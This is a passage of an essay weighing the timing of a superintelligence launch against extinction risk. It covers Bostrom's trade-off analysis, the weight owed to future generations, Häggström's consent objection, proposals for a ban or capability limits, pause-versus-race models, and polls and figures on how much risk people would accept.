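Counting future people would affect the timing of superintelligence even if humanity's future were fairly short. About 62 million people would die during a year's delay. If each would otherwise have lived another 1,400 years, the loss is 87 billion years of life. For people alive today, one percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of 112 billion years, so a year's delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 points. If we also count a trillion future people, each with a life of 70 years, one point means an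 expected loss of 812 billion years, and the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by only about 0.1 points.

A 2009 blog post, *Against person affecting views*, gives an example of what the person-affecting view leaves out. In it, everyone alive becomes sterile, most people are unhappy about it but carry on with their lives, and humanity dies out. If only existing people matter, the only loss is their unhappiness. Defenders of the view can answer that never being conceived harms nobody, and that their view already counts existing people's wish for humanity to continue.

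It is unclear how strong that wish is. In 2019 Stefan Schubert and colleagues reported that most people they surveyed did not see human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed 80 percent of humanity. More people saw it as uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term future.

Counting future people doesn't always favour caution, though. When Jones gives the future much more weight, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves them. With fewer deaths and the same birth rate, the population grows faster, so success creates many more years of life. But this model compares launching now with never launching. If the same medicine would still be available after another century of safety work, future generations would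 lose little from the delay and would be more likely to exist.

### Consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes several of these objections in *Full speed ahead!* and adds one about consent. He complains that Bostrom's analysis counts people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Claiming that they would accept far more if they understood their own interests is paternalistic, and a mistake here could kill everyone.

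Häggström asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom has answered a similar objection by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can help a patient decide without taking the decision away from them. That is reasonable, and Bostrom states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the comparison with surgery is weakest here, because each heart patient can accept or refuse an operation individually, while a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on 8 billion people at once, including many who are healthy.

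Supporters of an early launch can reply that nobody asks the 62 million people who die each year whether they agree to a delay. Many philosophers think it matters that those people would die of illnesses nobody chose to give them, whereas a launch would impose a new danger. This difference matters less if a government bans the technology, because the government is then stopping people from attempting a rescue. Even so, a dying person's claim to a possible cure does not obviously include a right to risk everyone else's life for it.

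### Calls for agreement

Many people have asked for something close to the consent Häggström wants. On 22 October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in" (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Its signatories came from across the political spectrum, and the institute's newsletter lists Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

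The second condition gives the people at risk a role that netting does not. But the statement doesn't define "strong" or specify which public must agree, so a government could claim to meet the condition with a vote in one country. It also doesn't set a level of risk that would count as safe, so some scientists might accept a remaining 1 percent chance of extinction under the first condition while others reject it.

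On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Such limits could allow more time for safety research, but most of the people at risk would have no part in the agreement.

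The same day, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Governments represent far more of the people at risk than companies do, but the G20 consists mainly of large economies, and most countries are not members in their own right.

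Whether rival states would keep such an agreement depends partly on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the choice between pausing and racing, and finds that above a certain risk of catastrophe, a purely self-interested state's best response is to pause. That threshold depends on how far ahead one side is, and the paper treats 15 percent as a plausible risk of catastrophe. If both states believe the risk is above their thresholds, they have a reason to pause even if they don't trust each other's motives. If one believes the risk is far lower, it may race and endanger the other's citizens as well as its own.

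Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early, push the work to less cooperative states or the military, or let computing power build up until a sudden jump in AI capabilities follows. A temporary pause might also become permanent if each new group of leaders is healthy and far from old age, and so has its own reason to wait. Bostrom prefers a pause in which a leading company uses up its own head start, partly because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. That makes it the easiest kind to arrange, but it also lets the least cautious rival decide when it ends.

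### How much risk would people accept?

Polls more often ask whether to build superintelligence than what chance of disaster would be worth taking. A reader's comment on *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post by plex (2025), quotes a poll of American adults in which 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. These answers suggest that most Americans would accept much less risk than the simplest model allows. But no surgery or vaccine is proven completely safe, so the answers do not show how much risk people would accept, and the poll covered only one country.

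The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of an existential catastrophe that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. He has said that his own might be as high as 2 percent. A forum post, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, compares the Faust parameter to Jones's cutoffs. Aaronson's figure is roughly Jones's cutoff for fast growth without longer lives when γ is 3, and far below the cutoffs that include longer lives.

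Economists can also estimate people's tolerance for risk from what they pay for safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that Americans would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Even without counting future generations, most versions of the model justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on making AI safer. But like the value of a statistical life, this price holds only for small risks, so people would probably demand more to accept a 1 percent chance of death.

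Safety rules suggest that the acceptable risk is even lower. Britain's limit for the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. A single 1 percent gamble equals a century of risk at that limit, and the 19 percent in Bostrom's formula equals 1,900 years.

Even an informed world vote would not remove the conflict between age groups. In the example where success adds 20 years to everyone's life, accepting a 30 percent risk of extinction benefits anyone with fewer than about 47 years left. These people are probably more than half the world's population and a larger majority of its voters. Those who would lose are mostly young, and many of them could not vote.
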